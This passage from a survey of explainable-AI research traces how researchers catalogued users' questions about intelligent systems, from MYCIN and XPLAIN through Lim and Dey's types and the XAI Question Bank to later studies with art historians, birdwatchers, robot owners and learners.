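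However, a familiar explanation may be false. Medical students used to learn that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the fluid around the brain and spinal cord suggests bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the explanation, though Clancey notes that it still works as a memory aid.

Clancey argues that adding the missing causal steps to MYCIN's rules could make the program worse at diagnosis. A doctor usually cannot confirm each step of an infection and often infers the route from the diagnosis, so a program that tried to establish every step first would waste time on questions nobody could answer. It makes more sense to store the justifications separately from the rules and consult them when someone asks.

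Clancey originally treated a justification as an objective record of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he preferred to call it a design rationale, which should describe what was wrong with the previous version of a model in light of how people had used it. He also regretted treating explanation as a transfer of knowledge from expert to program to user, and pointed to later research that treated it as a joint effort between the program and the person asking.

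### XPLAIN: keeping the reasons

William Swartout, then at MIT, found the same gap in a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is hard to prescribe because a helpful dose is close to a poisonous one. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981), he compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe and bake a good cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. A program can likewise calculate a good dose without any record of why each step is there.

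Before designing a solution, Swartout looked at what users asked. In spring 1979 he had medical students and fellows (doctors in specialist training) run the Digitalis Advisor and ask questions aloud. He answered the questions himself and recorded the sessions. He did not analyse the transcripts formally, but saw three kinds of question in them.

Some questions were about the program's methods, such as how it calculated a target amount of digitalis in the body. In others, users wanted a justification. One asked why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The remaining questions were about meaning. The program had asked whether the patient's renal (kidney) function was "stable", and a user wasn't sure how to answer for a patient whose kidney function was abnormal but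 not changing.

The existing program could answer only the first kind of question, by translating its code into English, and the results were often confusing. For a patient with myxedema, a severe thyroid deficiency, it reported that it had set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67 and added myxedema to "the reasons of reduction". The second step is bookkeeping that a doctor would never think of as part of treatment. The explanation did not make clear that the program was going to reduce the dose, and it included no medical reason for the reduction.

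A programmer could write a reason beside each step and have the computer display it on request. Swartout rejected this because someone might change the code and forget to change the text, and because the programmer would have to foresee every question. His alternative, XPLAIN, uses the knowledge it is given to write the advice program itself and records how it did so.

Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, divides that knowledge into two parts. The *domain model* contains facts, such as what high calcium can do to the heart. The *domain principles* contain methods, such as how to allow for a patient's sensitivity to a drug. A component called the Writer combines them in the following way:

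1. It starts with the goal of administering digitalis and divides it into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
2. It finds a principle for that goal. If something about a patient makes a drug's harmful effects worse, the patient should get less of the drug.
3. It searches the domain model for conditions that can cause a dangerous change that too much digitalis can also cause. High calcium and low potassium both qualify, because either can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic and potentially fatal heart rhythm.
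4. It writes code that checks for each condition and reduces the dose if the condition is present. It continues dividing goals until it reaches basic operations such as multiplication.

The Writer produces a tree of all these goals, which Swartout calls the *refinement structure*. When a doctor asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree and the facts that led to it. It can then answer that high calcium and digitalis both increase the risk of the same dangerous rhythm, so the program reduces the dose. Unlike MYCIN's history tree, which records what happened in one consultation, XPLAIN's tree records how the program came to have its steps. If MYCIN had been built this way, a doctor who kept asking about the tetracycline rule could eventually have learned about the drug's effect on teeth.

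Separating facts from methods also makes the knowledge easier to reuse. The principle about sensitivity holds for many drugs, so a programmer could apply it to another drug by changing the domain model.

XPLAIN's justifications accurately reflect how the Writer produced the code, but if a fact that people put into the domain model is wrong, both the program and its justification will contain the error. The 1981 version covered just three of the conditions that increase sensitivity to digitalis. Swartout also left the third kind of question unanswered. To clear up the confusion about "stable", a program would have to represent what the user thinks the word means and how that differs from its own use. Mary could have the same trouble with "credit inquiry".

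The approach is also hard to transfer to the network that refused Mary's loan. XPLAIN can justify a step because it has a record of why the Writer included it. Training a neural network adjusts its numbers until the outputs fit past cases, so it leaves no comparable record of why each of the 262 numbers has its value.

### Asking users what they want to know

By 1990 almost all commercial software for building expert systems could explain why it was asking a question and how it had reached a conclusion. The range of questions was still narrow when researchers turned to *context-aware applications*, which act on information about a user's situation, often from sensors. For example, a phone might silence itself when it detects a meeting. Its owner may not know what the phone has sensed or even that it has made a decision, so she has more to ask about than someone who has just typed in all the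 facts.

In *Assessing Demand for Intelligibility in Context-Aware Applications* (2009), Brian Lim and Anind Dey investigated what people would ask, using scenarios based on four real-world applications in two experiments. The first was an open-ended experiment to find out what kinds of information people wanted and in what circumstances. In the second, they asked people which of these kinds they would want and tested whether receiving the information would satisfy them. This goes further than Swartout's trials, which collected users' questions but did not check whether a particular type of answer satisfied them.

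The types that came out of this work are easiest to see with the invented example of the phone:

| Type | A question the phone's owner might ask |
|---|---|
| Input | What information does it use? |
| Output | What actions can it take? |
| Why | Why did it silence itself just now? |
| Why not | Why didn't it do so in yesterday's meeting? |
| How | How does it decide that I am in a meeting? |
| What if | What would it do if I left the room? |
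| What else | What else has it done besides turning off the sound? |
| Certainty | How sure is it that this is a meeting? |
| Control | How can I change what it does? |

MYCIN already answered several of these. Its HOW and WHY commands covered parts of "how" and "why", users could type "why not" questions, and it printed certainty factors with its conclusions. "Control" is different because it concerns what the owner can do, much like Mary's question about how to make the changes on her list.

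Which answers users wanted depended on the circumstances, including how critical the situation was. Someone may want to know how certain a system is before acting on a medical alarm, but not care how certain it is about a routine reminder. Lim and Dey therefore did not recommend showing every user every type of answer. Their list describes what people may want to know, and a designer still has to decide which answers to offer in each situation.

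People might want an answer that does little to improve their understanding. Lim, Dey and Daniel Avrahami tested understanding separately in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), a controlled study with more than 200 participants. They showed participants examples of a system's behaviour with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well the participants understood the system. The study compared four types of explanation: the reasons for what the system had done ("why"), the reasons it had not done something else ("why not"), what would produce a given result ("how to"), and what the system would do with different inputs ("what if").

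People who received "why" explanations understood the system better and felt more trust in it. Those who received "why not" explanations understood less than the "why" group but still performed adequately. The other two types helped less. The understanding test measures perlocutionary effect. Trust is weaker evidence, because people can trust a system they have misunderstood.

The researchers chose which explanations people saw, so they measured how well each type teaches someone about a system, not how well it answers a question the person already has. The result therefore doesn't mean that designers should offer only "why" explanations. The phone's owner, wondering why it rang during yesterday's meeting, needs the "why not" answer even if "why" answers would teach her more about the phone in general.

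Lim and Dey later built the Intelligibility Toolkit, software that generates eight types of explanation automatically, so designers don't have to program each one from scratch. Their question types were also used beyond context-aware computing. The XAI Question Bank, a later list with nine categories for machine learning, keeps input, output, why, why not, how and what if, but has no separate category for "what else" or "control".

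## The XAI Question Bank: a list built from methods and checked with designers

Lim and Dey found their question types by asking people what they would want to know. In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) instead listed existing explanation methods, worked out which questions each method could answer, and then asked designers whether users really had those questions.

All three worked at IBM. By then, product teams could download a growing number of explanation methods but had little guidance on which to use. Liao and her co-authors doubted that the most popular output, a list of the features that most influenced a prediction, met users' needs. A doctor probably gains very little from learning that sneezing and headache contributed to a prediction of flu.

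The XAI Question Bank is a structured list of about 50 questions that users may ask about an AI system. It soon became a standard reference. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of studies with users, calls it a representative work on what people need explained. Bryan-Kinns (2026) draws on it for a deck of cards in *Explainable AI Design Cards*.

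### Building the list

Liao and colleagues distinguished an explanation method, a general way of explaining, from the algorithms that carry it out. A talk by Liao, also titled *Questioning the AI*, gives the example of a model that mistakes a photograph of a husky for a wolf. One method of answering a user who asks why is to show how much each part of the picture contributed to the result. Several algorithms can do this, including SHAP and LIME, which makes small changes to the picture and fits a simple model to how the output changes. The choice between SHAP and LIME doesn't affect which questions the method is matched to.

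Liao and colleagues took most of their list of methods from a classification by Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues, which had three groups: methods that explain a whole model, those that explain one prediction, and those that show how the output changes when the input changes. They added a fourth group, methods that explain by giving examples. They ignored distinctions that only a data scientist would care about, such as how complex the model is, and kept those a user would notice, such as whether the explanation consists of rules or weights. This left nine methods.

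They then matched each method to questions. Four of Lim and Dey's types, "how", "why", "why not" and "what if", carried over directly to machine learning. Some methods could also be used to answer questions outside these four, so Liao and colleagues added two types. With "how to be that", a user asks what would have to change for a case to get a different result, usually with as little change as possible. With "how to still be this", the user asks how much could change without altering the result.

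The last three categories (input, output and performance) did not come from the nine methods. Liao and colleagues included them because they took a broad view of explaining, in which facts about a model's training data or error rate also help people understand it. Four other XAI experts reviewed how the methods were matched to questions.

The table below gives one question from each category, as reprinted in *Information That Matters* (2024), and a version that Mary might ask about her refused loan. An "instance" is a single case, such as her application.

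| Category | A question from the bank | Mary's version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What kind of data does the system learn from? | Whose loans did the network learn from? |
| Output | What does the system output mean? | What does "Bad" mean? |
| Performance | How often does the system make mistakes? | How often is it wrong about people like me? |
| How | How does the system make predictions? | What does it look for in a credit report? |
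| Why | Why is this instance given this prediction? | Why did it classify me as "Bad"? |
| Why not | Why is this instance predicted P instead of Q? | Why "Bad" and not "Good"? |
| What if | What would the system predict if this instance changes to ...? | What if my last inquiry were a year old? |
| How to be that | How should this instance change to get a different prediction? | What would I have to change to get "Good"? |
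| How to still be this | What is the scope of change permitted to still get the same prediction? | How many accounts could I open and still get "Good"? |

The last question would be more useful to an applicant who has already been approved. "Input" has a narrower meaning in the question bank than it had for Lim and Dey. They used it for the information a system is using, such as what a phone has sensed, but in the question bank it refers to the model's training data. Questions about the features a model considers come under "how". Later versions of the question bank avoid the confusion by calling the category "data".

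"Why not" and "how to be that" are hard to tell apart, and Liao and Varshney (2022) acknowledge in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* that the difference can depend on context. They suggest that people ask "why not" when a result surprises them and they want to compare it with the one they expected, and "how to be that" when they want a remedy. An answer to "how to be that" should therefore include only changes the person can make.

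### How much one method can answer

Liao and colleagues matched the nine methods to questions as follows:

| Method | What it shows | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Global feature importance | How much weight the model gives each feature overall | How |
| Decision-tree approximation | A readable tree that imitates the model | How, why, why not, what if |
| Rule extraction | If-then rules that imitate the model | How, why, why not, what if |
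| Local feature importance | How much each feature contributed to one prediction | Why |
| Local rules or trees | A rule that guarantees this prediction | Why, how to still be this |
| Feature influence | How the prediction changes as one feature changes | What if, how to be that, how to still be this |
| Contrastive or counterfactual features | Which features would change the prediction if they were different | Why, why not, how to be that |
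| Representative examples | Similar cases with the same result | Why, how to still be this |
| Counterfactual examples | Similar cases with a different result | Why, why not, how to be that |

SHAP is a form of local feature importance, so it answers questions in only one of the nine categories. CEM, the method behind Mary's page, is a contrastive method and covers three. Approximate trees and rules cover four, but not in every case, because a simple tree that imitates a complex model will mispredict the model's decision for some applicants and can't explain those decisions.

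No method in the table covers more than four of the nine categories, so a lender that shows every applicant the output of one method leaves at least five uncovered. Three of these are input, output and performance, which no method could have covered because Liao and colleagues added them separately. SHAP also misses five of the other six.

### Twenty designers and 170 questions

To find out whether users had these questions, Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 people who worked on the design of AI products at IBM. The interviews covered 16 products, most of which helped people analyse information or make decisions. About two-thirds of the products gave users some description of the data or algorithm, but little more than a third explained individual decisions.

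Each interview lasted between 45 and 60 minutes. The designers first listed all the questions they thought users would ask about their product. The interviewers then showed them the categories on six cards. After a pilot, they had combined "why" with "why not" and put "what if" and the two "how to" types on a single card. The first merger fits van Fraassen's theory, in which every why-question already contains a contrast. For each card, the designers said whether users had asked such questions and, if not, when they might. If there was time, they also ranked the cards.

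The order of the interview mattered because designers who saw the cards first might have repeated the questions on them, making the list look more complete than it was.

The recordings came to about 1,000 minutes. Liao and colleagues found 607 passages in them that concerned explanation, and 170 questions from users. Of these questions, 124 fitted one of the nine categories and 46 did not. They set aside 22 of the 46 because they did not apply to AI products in general. One, for example, asked for a summary of an article. The other 24 reduced to five new forms, which the bank lists under "others":

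- How will the system change over time?
- How can someone improve it?
- Why does it use, or not use, this feature, rule or data?
- What does this machine-learning term mean?
- What results have other people had with it?

The nine categories covered 73 per cent of the questions, or 84 per cent without the 22 that Liao and colleagues set aside. However, a question counts as covered if it fits under a heading, even if no method can answer it. Users' most common question about output was how to make the best use of it, which none of the nine methods can answer. Many covered questions were also new to the list, such as how large the training sample was and whether it left out important groups. Liao and colleagues added these to the bank as well.

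Two of Mary's questions still have no obvious place in the question bank. "What is a credit inquiry?" resembles its question about terms, but that question covers only machine learning terms, and "inquiry" is a banking term. The "How to be that" category covers which values she needs to reach, but not how to reach them.

The designers often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top, and users of every product asked such questions, usually after something unexpected. Existing methods were better at answering "why" than "why not". One designer of a sales inventory tool had tried LIME. It could show that an item was unlikely to sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Another complained that highlighting the keywords behind a result did not explain an error and could make it seem stranger.

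Performance repeatedly came last, which surprised the researchers. Designers were reluctant to show accuracy figures because lay users might not know how to interpret them, and because a model can do worse on a customer's data than it did in testing. Users would have to check the model's work in any case, and they were more interested in what kinds of mistakes to expect and whether the system was good enough for a particular job.

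"What if" and the two "how to" types also ranked low. The designers could recall users asking only three questions of these types, out of 170. But when they saw these types on the cards, several designers thought of uses for them. One thought supply-chain managers might like to change a recommendation and see the effect on cost.

### When a question becomes important

The same category could be essential to one product and irrelevant to another. Liao and colleagues sorted the designers' reasons for this into five factors: why the user wants an explanation, when they want it, the type of algorithm or data, the kind of decision they face, and the kind of user they are.

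A designer of supply-chain software gave an example of the first factor. When the system predicts that a delivery will be late, users want to know why because the reason determines what they do next. If the cause is bad weather, they can do nothing, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call. Other users want to judge how far to rely on a system, or to learn how to get better results from it. Doctors whose notes fed into one product wanted to know how it extracted information so that they could write their notes to suit it.

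People also ask different questions at different times. They tend to ask about training data and output when they start using a system, and about individual predictions when one looks wrong. Liao and Varshney describe a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when she first learns to use it, but wants an explanation of its assessment of a particular patient when she is treating them. Her job is the same both times, so a guide that assigned explanations by job title would not account for this difference.

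For lay users, the type of data may matter more than the specific algorithm. For example, an explanation can highlight keywords only if the data is text. Decisions also vary in how critical, urgent or complex they are. One designer said that doctors put up with many false alarms from a system that looks for tumours, because a missed tumour could change a patient's life. They need to know that the system's makers deliberately accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer tumours. Users with a background in AI or data analysis were more likely to ask how the whole model works, as were people responsible for quality control.

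Liao and colleagues offered the five factors as a guide to where designers should look, but did not try to work out how the factors combine. They concluded that a team has to find out what the users of its own product want to know.

### From questions to a design

Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, set out a procedure for doing this. They developed it in workshops with 11 designers, data scientists and XAI researchers, then revised it after comments from ten more people. It has four steps:

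1. Designers ask users what they would want to know about the system, why they would ask, and what a good answer would look like.
2. The team sorts the questions into categories and decides which to answer first. It also summarises what users hope to do with the answers.
3. Designers and engineers choose a technique for each of these categories.
4. They build a design, check it against what users hope to do, and revise it.

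For the third step, Liao and colleagues reversed the earlier table, so that a team can start with a question and look up ways to answer it. They suggest SHAP or LIME for "why", and CEM for "why not" and both "how to" types. For "what if", they suggest a plot of how the prediction changes as one feature changes. For questions about data, output and performance, they suggest documents, such as a fact sheet about the model. Each entry describes the answer in plain words for designers and names software for engineers. One data scientist who commented on the process said that people talking about XAI only ever mention LIME and SHAP.

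Teams that can't interview many users can use the bank as a checklist and ask a few people which questions apply to them. The checklist may also bring out implicit questions. A nurse who would never think to ask about training data might see the question there and realise she needs the answer. A team can also go through the checklist without any users, but it is then guessing which questions apply, as MYCIN's designers did.

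### A hospital tries the process

In 2020, an IBM team was working with a large hospital on a system to predict which patients were at risk of events such as an unplanned hospital stay. The model was a neural network that had learned mainly from insurance claims. The team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four from IBM and five from the hospital, and collected 54 questions. Each person had between three and twelve, and the one with twelve had worked with AI systems extensively, which suggests that people need some knowledge of AI to think of many questions.

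The participants did not use the bank's wording. Instead of asking which features led to a prediction, they asked what other illnesses made the patient high-risk, so the researchers had to translate. Four categories stood out:

| Category | Participants who asked, out of nine | What the team decided to show |
|---|---|---|
| Why | 9 | The patient's risk factors and how much each contributed |
| How to be that | 6 | Changes that would lower the predicted risk, found with CEM |
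| Data | 5 | The source, size and make-up of the training data, and what it lacked |
| Performance | 4 | How uncertain the model was about each prediction |

Users who asked about performance wanted to know which patients the system might get wrong, not its standard accuracy figure. The engineers thought they could describe the system's weak points only in general and possibly unreliable terms, so the team settled for showing the uncertainty of each prediction. In the earlier interviews, IBM's designers had repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users didn't know what to do with them, and it isn't clear that these users would find them any easier to act on.

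The answer to "how to be that" needed the most work. In the first design, the team listed the changes that CEM had found, with the effect of each on the patient's risk. The list included a past visit to the emergency department, which nobody can undo. One participant had already said that suggestions must be practical, and that staff could hardly phone everyone born in July. The list also didn't include ways to change the factors that could be changed.

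The engineers therefore altered CEM so that it no longer suggested changes to features nobody can change. Then, with help from healthcare experts, the team linked common risk factors to things a doctor could do. The revised design shows information about a vaccine and a link to order it next to the risk of pneumonia, and stop-smoking programmes next to smoking.

Mary's page has the same fault as the first design. A similar fix would be to explain hard and soft inquiries next to the target for her last inquiry.

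The team collected comments on its design from the same participants, but Liao and colleagues left out the results and the final system for commercial reasons. The published case shows that a team could follow the process and that the process exposed a serious fault in the design. It contains no evidence that doctors understood the system better or made better decisions as a result.

The only other test, a crime analytics project, had completed just the first half of the process when the paper came out. Its users set up their own models as well as receiving predictions, and they asked questions the bank had no category for, such as what data a model needed and how to configure it.

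### Whose questions are in the bank?

Liao and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their interviews reflected only designers' views, so they could not claim a complete analysis of users' needs. The 20 designers remembered only three questions about what would change a result, while in the hospital case six of the nine doctors and nurses asked how to lower a patient's risk. The comparison is rough, because few commercial products in 2020 explained what would change a result, and a doctor's job is to lower risks. Still, a list based only on what the designers remembered might have left out a question that most of the hospital's users cared about.

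The bank included "How to be that" because methods such as CEM could answer it. Starting from methods helped by adding questions that designers rarely heard, but a question no method could answer made the list only if it came up in an interview. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) object in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* that a need should count whether or not anyone knows how to meet it. They also found some of the bank's questions vague or hard to tell apart.

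The designers all worked for one company, as did the 21 people who helped develop the design process. Their products mainly supported decisions, and many of the bank's questions refer to a "prediction". That wording suits a system that scores loan applications better than one that writes text or carries out tasks. Liao and colleagues wrote of their original list, "We do not claim the exhaustiveness of this list", and invited others to revise and expand it.

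Asking users directly doesn't always fill the gaps. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) follows the developers of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from video. The developers asked clinicians what explanations they would need to trust the system. Even when shown mock-ups, the clinicians struggled to answer because they had little experience with AI and were focused on real patients. One alternative the developers considered was to put the system into the clinic and see what the clinicians asked.

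## Do the lists fit other users? Tests with end users, robot owners and learners

The XAI Question Bank relied on designers at one company, who described what they remembered users asking. Other researchers have since collected questions from the people who would receive the explanations. Some watched people at work and noted what they wondered about, while others gave people a checklist or asked them to write down their questions. The questions people asked depended a good deal on the method used.

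### Art historians thinking aloud

Sipos and colleagues studied how well the bank captures the questions people have while using an AI system. In March and April 2022 they watched 12 art historians use imgs.ai, a search engine that finds visually similar pictures in museum collections. Each participant spent about 25 minutes looking for images for their own current research while thinking aloud. The researchers did not encourage them to talk about explanations, so any questions arose from the work itself.

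Three of the researchers then coded the transcripts independently. They had agreed on a working definition for each of the bank's 49 questions, and they marked every passage that expressed one of them. If a passage expressed a need that none of the 49 covered, they marked it as a possible new question. After each of four rounds they discussed every code until they agreed. Finally, they dropped new questions that would make sense only for imgs.ai, which left 11:

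- two about the interface: what the system allows a user to do, and what a particular button or menu does;
- two about settings: how a setting affects the system, and what would happen if the user changed it;
- four about output: where a result comes from, what range of material the results cover, how many there can be, and why the system showed something before the user had done anything;
- two about change: how updates have affected the system, and whether it learns from this user's behaviour;
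- one about who made the system and who is responsible for it.

The bank already had questions about settings, but only about settings that developers choose. A user of imgs.ai can choose how the program measures the similarity between two pictures, and the participants wanted to know what difference that made. The bank also had a question about the size of the training data, whereas several art historians wanted to know how many pictures from a particular museum the tool could return. They often asked who had made the tool, because that affected how much they felt they could rely on it.

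People ask "What does this button do?" about every kind of software, so it is debatable whether the question calls for an explanation of AI. Liao and colleagues had left usability questions out of the bank. But some controls in imgs.ai change how the model compares pictures, so a user who doesn't understand them can't understand the results either. Sipos and colleagues therefore gave interface questions their own category. They also moved the bank's question about machine-learning terms into it, reasoning that users meet such terms only if the interface displays them.

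The 11 additions show that the bank was incomplete, but not by how much, because Sipos and colleagues do not report what share of their participants' questions it covered. Liao and colleagues did report this for the designers' questions. The participants in the Sipos study were also specialists in one subject who used one search tool. The four questions about output suit a system that retrieves existing objects, each with its own origin, better than one that calculates a credit score.

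### Birdwatchers who were curious about everything, up to a point

Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Help Me Help the AI*, turned the bank into a survey for users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. They chose 20 users with varied knowledge of birds and of AI. Seven knew little or nothing about AI, and five used, studied or worked with it in their daily lives. They interviewed each user by video for about an hour in July and August 2022.

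The survey listed questions from the bank's nine categories and from a tenth, transparency, which Kim and colleagues took from other research. Participants could tick that they knew the answer to a question, that they were curious about it, or both. For every question, most or all participants ticked at least one option. Taken alone, this result appears to support the bank strongly.

The interviewers then asked how much effort participants would make to find the answers. Ten of the 20 said they would not make much. One would have liked to ask, given the chance, but would not have contacted the app's developers. The most curious were three people who develop AI systems and three with an exceptionally strong interest in birds. But one of these birdwatchers would never have thought of the questions under "why", "why not", "what if" and the two "how to" categories. Another participant preferred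 not to know how the app worked, saying "I don't want to ruin the mystique."

The answers changed when the interviewers asked about using the app. Every participant wanted information that would help them get better results from it. Eight wanted it to show its confidence in an identification so they could decide when to believe it, whereas IBM's designers had seen little use for confidence scores. Others wanted to know which part of a recording contained the bird it had identified, because several birds often sing at once. The participants said this before seeing any examples of explanations.

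Some users had already experimented with the app by playing it the sounds of other animals or imitating birds. Two of them shortened recordings or removed the location to see whether the answer changed, so they were investigating "what if" questions without a question bank. Evidently, a person can have a question in practice but not recognise it, or not care about it, when it appears on a list in general terms.

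Kim and colleagues next showed the participants four kinds of explanation for three identifications, two of them wrong. One kind highlighted the important regions of the photograph, and another showed similar photographs from the training data. The third listed features such as a long beak, and the fourth matched parts of the bird to parts of other birds. Because the researchers had no access to Merlin's model, they made up the explanations and told the participants they had done so.

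Fourteen people said they would use explanations like these to get better at identifying birds themselves, twice as many as said they would use them to decide when to trust the app. Four wanted to learn how to give the app better photographs or recordings. One of them asked what they would have to change in a photo for the app to understand it better. This resembles the "how to be that" question, but the answer would have to be advice about photography. Another participant criticised the highlighted regions and the similar photographs for giving no such advice.

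The participants described what they intended to do, and nobody measured whether explanations improved their birdwatching. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which explanations helped beginners learn to tell birds apart, but the task was an easy choice between two species.

### 1,893 questions for a household robot

The largest of these collections comes from *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (2025), for which Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only 33 had ever interacted with a robot, and four had programmed one.

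Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing chores, such as folding laundry or packing a lunchbox. They also read two lists of what a robot had done while its owner was out. They wrote down questions they would want the robot to be able to answer about what they had just seen, and questions such a robot should be able to answer in general. They then rated the importance of each question from 1 to 5.

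The researchers discarded 144 of the 2,037 responses. Most of those 144 were commands phrased as questions, such as a request to clean the fridge. Wachowiak sorted the rest into 12 categories and 70 subcategories, drawn from the questions rather than from an existing list.

| Category | Share of questions | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? |
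| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| Assessment of the work | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the home | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
| How did you know | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
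| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | Do you need to be charged? |

A second person coded 96 of the questions and chose the same category for 79 per cent of them. Some disagreements arose because a question could be read in two ways. For example, someone who asks whether the robot can say if the household is low on forks may be asking about the robot's abilities or may just want to know about the forks. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that future participants also write an answer they would find satisfying, which would help to settle such cases.

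More than a third of the questions are about facts, such as what the robot did, what is in the kitchen or how long a job took. The XAI Question Bank has few entries that fit them because it focuses on predictions. MYCIN's designers came closer to covering such questions in the 1970s, when they provided for questions about what value the program had found for something and how it had found it. This comparison is rough because Wachowiak and colleagues did not code their data against either list.

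People tended to ask about what they had not been shown. Execution details made up 36 per cent of the questions after a written list but 16 per cent after a video, which showed most of those details. The videos prompted more questions about the robot's abilities and mental state.

### Frequent questions and important ones

The questions people asked most often were not the ones they rated most important. "Potential issues" ranked ninth of the 12 categories by frequency but first by average importance, at 4.01 out of 5. "How did you know" was close behind at about 3.95. "Why" had the second-lowest rating, 3.58, just above "mental state" at 3.53. A team that prioritized the most frequent questions would be late to address those about how a robot deals with accidents and makes sure it is acting correctly.

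Wachowiak and colleagues adjusted these averages with a statistical model, because some people rate everything highly and some scenarios seem more serious than others. The estimated standard deviation of participants' personal baselines was 0.58 points, more than the 0.48 points between the top and bottom categories. All the categories scored above 3.5, so even the lowest were fairly important to participants. Participants rated only their own questions, so someone who never thought to ask what happens when a robot drops a glass had no influence on the score for "potential issues".

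"Why" scored low here, whereas designers in the IBM interviews often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top. The difference may come from the situations. Users of IBM's products usually asked why after something unexpected, but most of the robots were doing their chores successfully, and only a few of the written lists included a failure, such as a broken plate. Wachowiak and colleagues want to add videos of robots making mistakes, which might well raise both the number of "why" questions and their importance.

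Participants' questions also differed with their experience of robots. The researchers compared 76 novices, who rated their experience between 1 and 3 on a seven-point scale, with 24 participants who rated it 4 or higher. Novices asked more about execution details (23.3 per cent of their questions, against 15.7 per cent for the experienced group) and the state of the home (9.8 against 3.1 per cent). The experienced group asked more about potential issues, by 4.6 percentage points, and about how the robot made decisions, by 3.5 points. The experienced group is small and the comparison exploratory, but a plausible reason for the pattern is that people need some idea of how robots fail before they can ask about it.

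### Questions and learning

A question may be common and highly rated even if its answer doesn't help people much. In *Explain with, rather than explain to*, Fisher, Rohlfing and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection between what people ask and what they learn in conversations with other people, with no AI system involved.

The participants were 40 native English speakers in 20 pairs. One member of each pair, the explainer, watched videos about 12 unfamiliar objects, including tools, musical instruments, foods and animals, and then told the other, the explainee, about them. The objects were on hand for one part of the session and absent for the other. Afterwards, the explainee saw pictures paired with names and had to say whether each name matched its picture.

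The researchers sorted the explainees' questions into six types, adapting a scheme from a study of parents and children at a museum exhibit. Five types covered an object's name, its function, other facts about it, what to do next in the session, and personal experience. The researchers added the sixth, requests for reassurance such as "Really?", after seeing it in their own recordings. Explainees asked 29 questions on average, though one asked nine and another 73. Questions about facts and names were the most common. Questions about function were nearly three times as frequent when explainees could see the object.

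Explainees got 80 per cent of the test right on average, compared with about half expected from guessing. Fisher and colleagues correlated the test score with how much people asked each type of question, separately for when the objects were present and absent. Only one of the 12 correlations was statistically significant. People who asked more about names while the objects were present scored higher, with a correlation of 0.60. The correlation for names was 0.35 when the objects were absent. With 20 explainees, a correlation of 0.35 could easily be chance, but the study was also too small to rule out a real effect.

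The result does not show that asking for names caused people to remember them. Fisher (2025) points out in *Adaptive Explanations*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the study, that the explainees knew about the test beforehand. Those who most wanted to do well may have both asked for more names and tried harder to remember them. The test also covered only names, so it could not measure what people learned by asking what an object was for. An equivalent test for Mary would check whether she remembered the term "credit inquiry", but knowing which inquiries count against her would be more useful.

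### A question bank for three groups of users

If novices and experts ask different questions, a question bank could specify who needs which answers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a bank of 112 questions that does this. The questions cover a model's predictions and the whole process of building it, including how developers prepared the data, chose a measure of success and trained the model.

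They divide users by their skill in data analysis. *Domain experts*, such as doctors, know their own field but little about machine learning. *Data analysts* understand machine learning well enough to interpret results for domain experts, and *data scientists* build and improve the models. These are some of the assignments:

| Question, in simpler words | Domain experts | Data analysts | Data scientists |
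|---|---|---|---|
| What is the output? | Yes | | |
| What small changes would lead to a different prediction? | Yes | Yes | |
| Is the model fair? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are the data good enough? | | Yes | Yes |
| Where does the model make mistakes? | | Yes | Yes |
| How does the model learn? | | | Yes |

Paterakis and colleagues proposed this assignment but did not test it with the three groups. They drew on two earlier question banks, published studies of users, and comments from their own teams and outside partners. They suggest researchers could use the bank as a benchmark in future user studies.

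Some of the assignments look doubtful given what users have said. Domain experts are not assigned the question "Where does the model make mistakes?", yet some of the doctors and nurses in IBM's hospital project asked about that. Three birdwatchers with little knowledge of AI wanted to understand what Merlin could and couldn't do, and two of them had tried to fool it with sounds that didn't come from birds.

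Sorting people by skill in data analysis also leaves out other differences. In the Merlin study, people with a strong interest in birds tended to be more curious about the app's AI, even if they did not work with AI. A person's questions can also change over time. The assignment could still be a reasonable starting point for a team that knows nothing else about its users, as long as people can ask for answers meant for other groups.

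### Three meanings of "validated"

Someone who calls a question list validated may mean that users ask the questions on it, that it covers what users ask, or that answering the questions helps. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

| Study | Do users ask these questions? | Does the list cover what they ask? | Do the answers help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sipos and colleagues | Yes, some of the bank's questions came up unprompted | No, 11 were missing | Not tested |
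| Kim and colleagues | They ticked them on a survey, often with little curiosity | Open questions brought out more specific practical needs | Users said how they would use explanations |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Yes, when asked to write questions | Not tested on new questions | Users rated importance, not benefit |
| Fisher and colleagues | Yes, in conversation | Not tested on new conversations | One correlation, for names |
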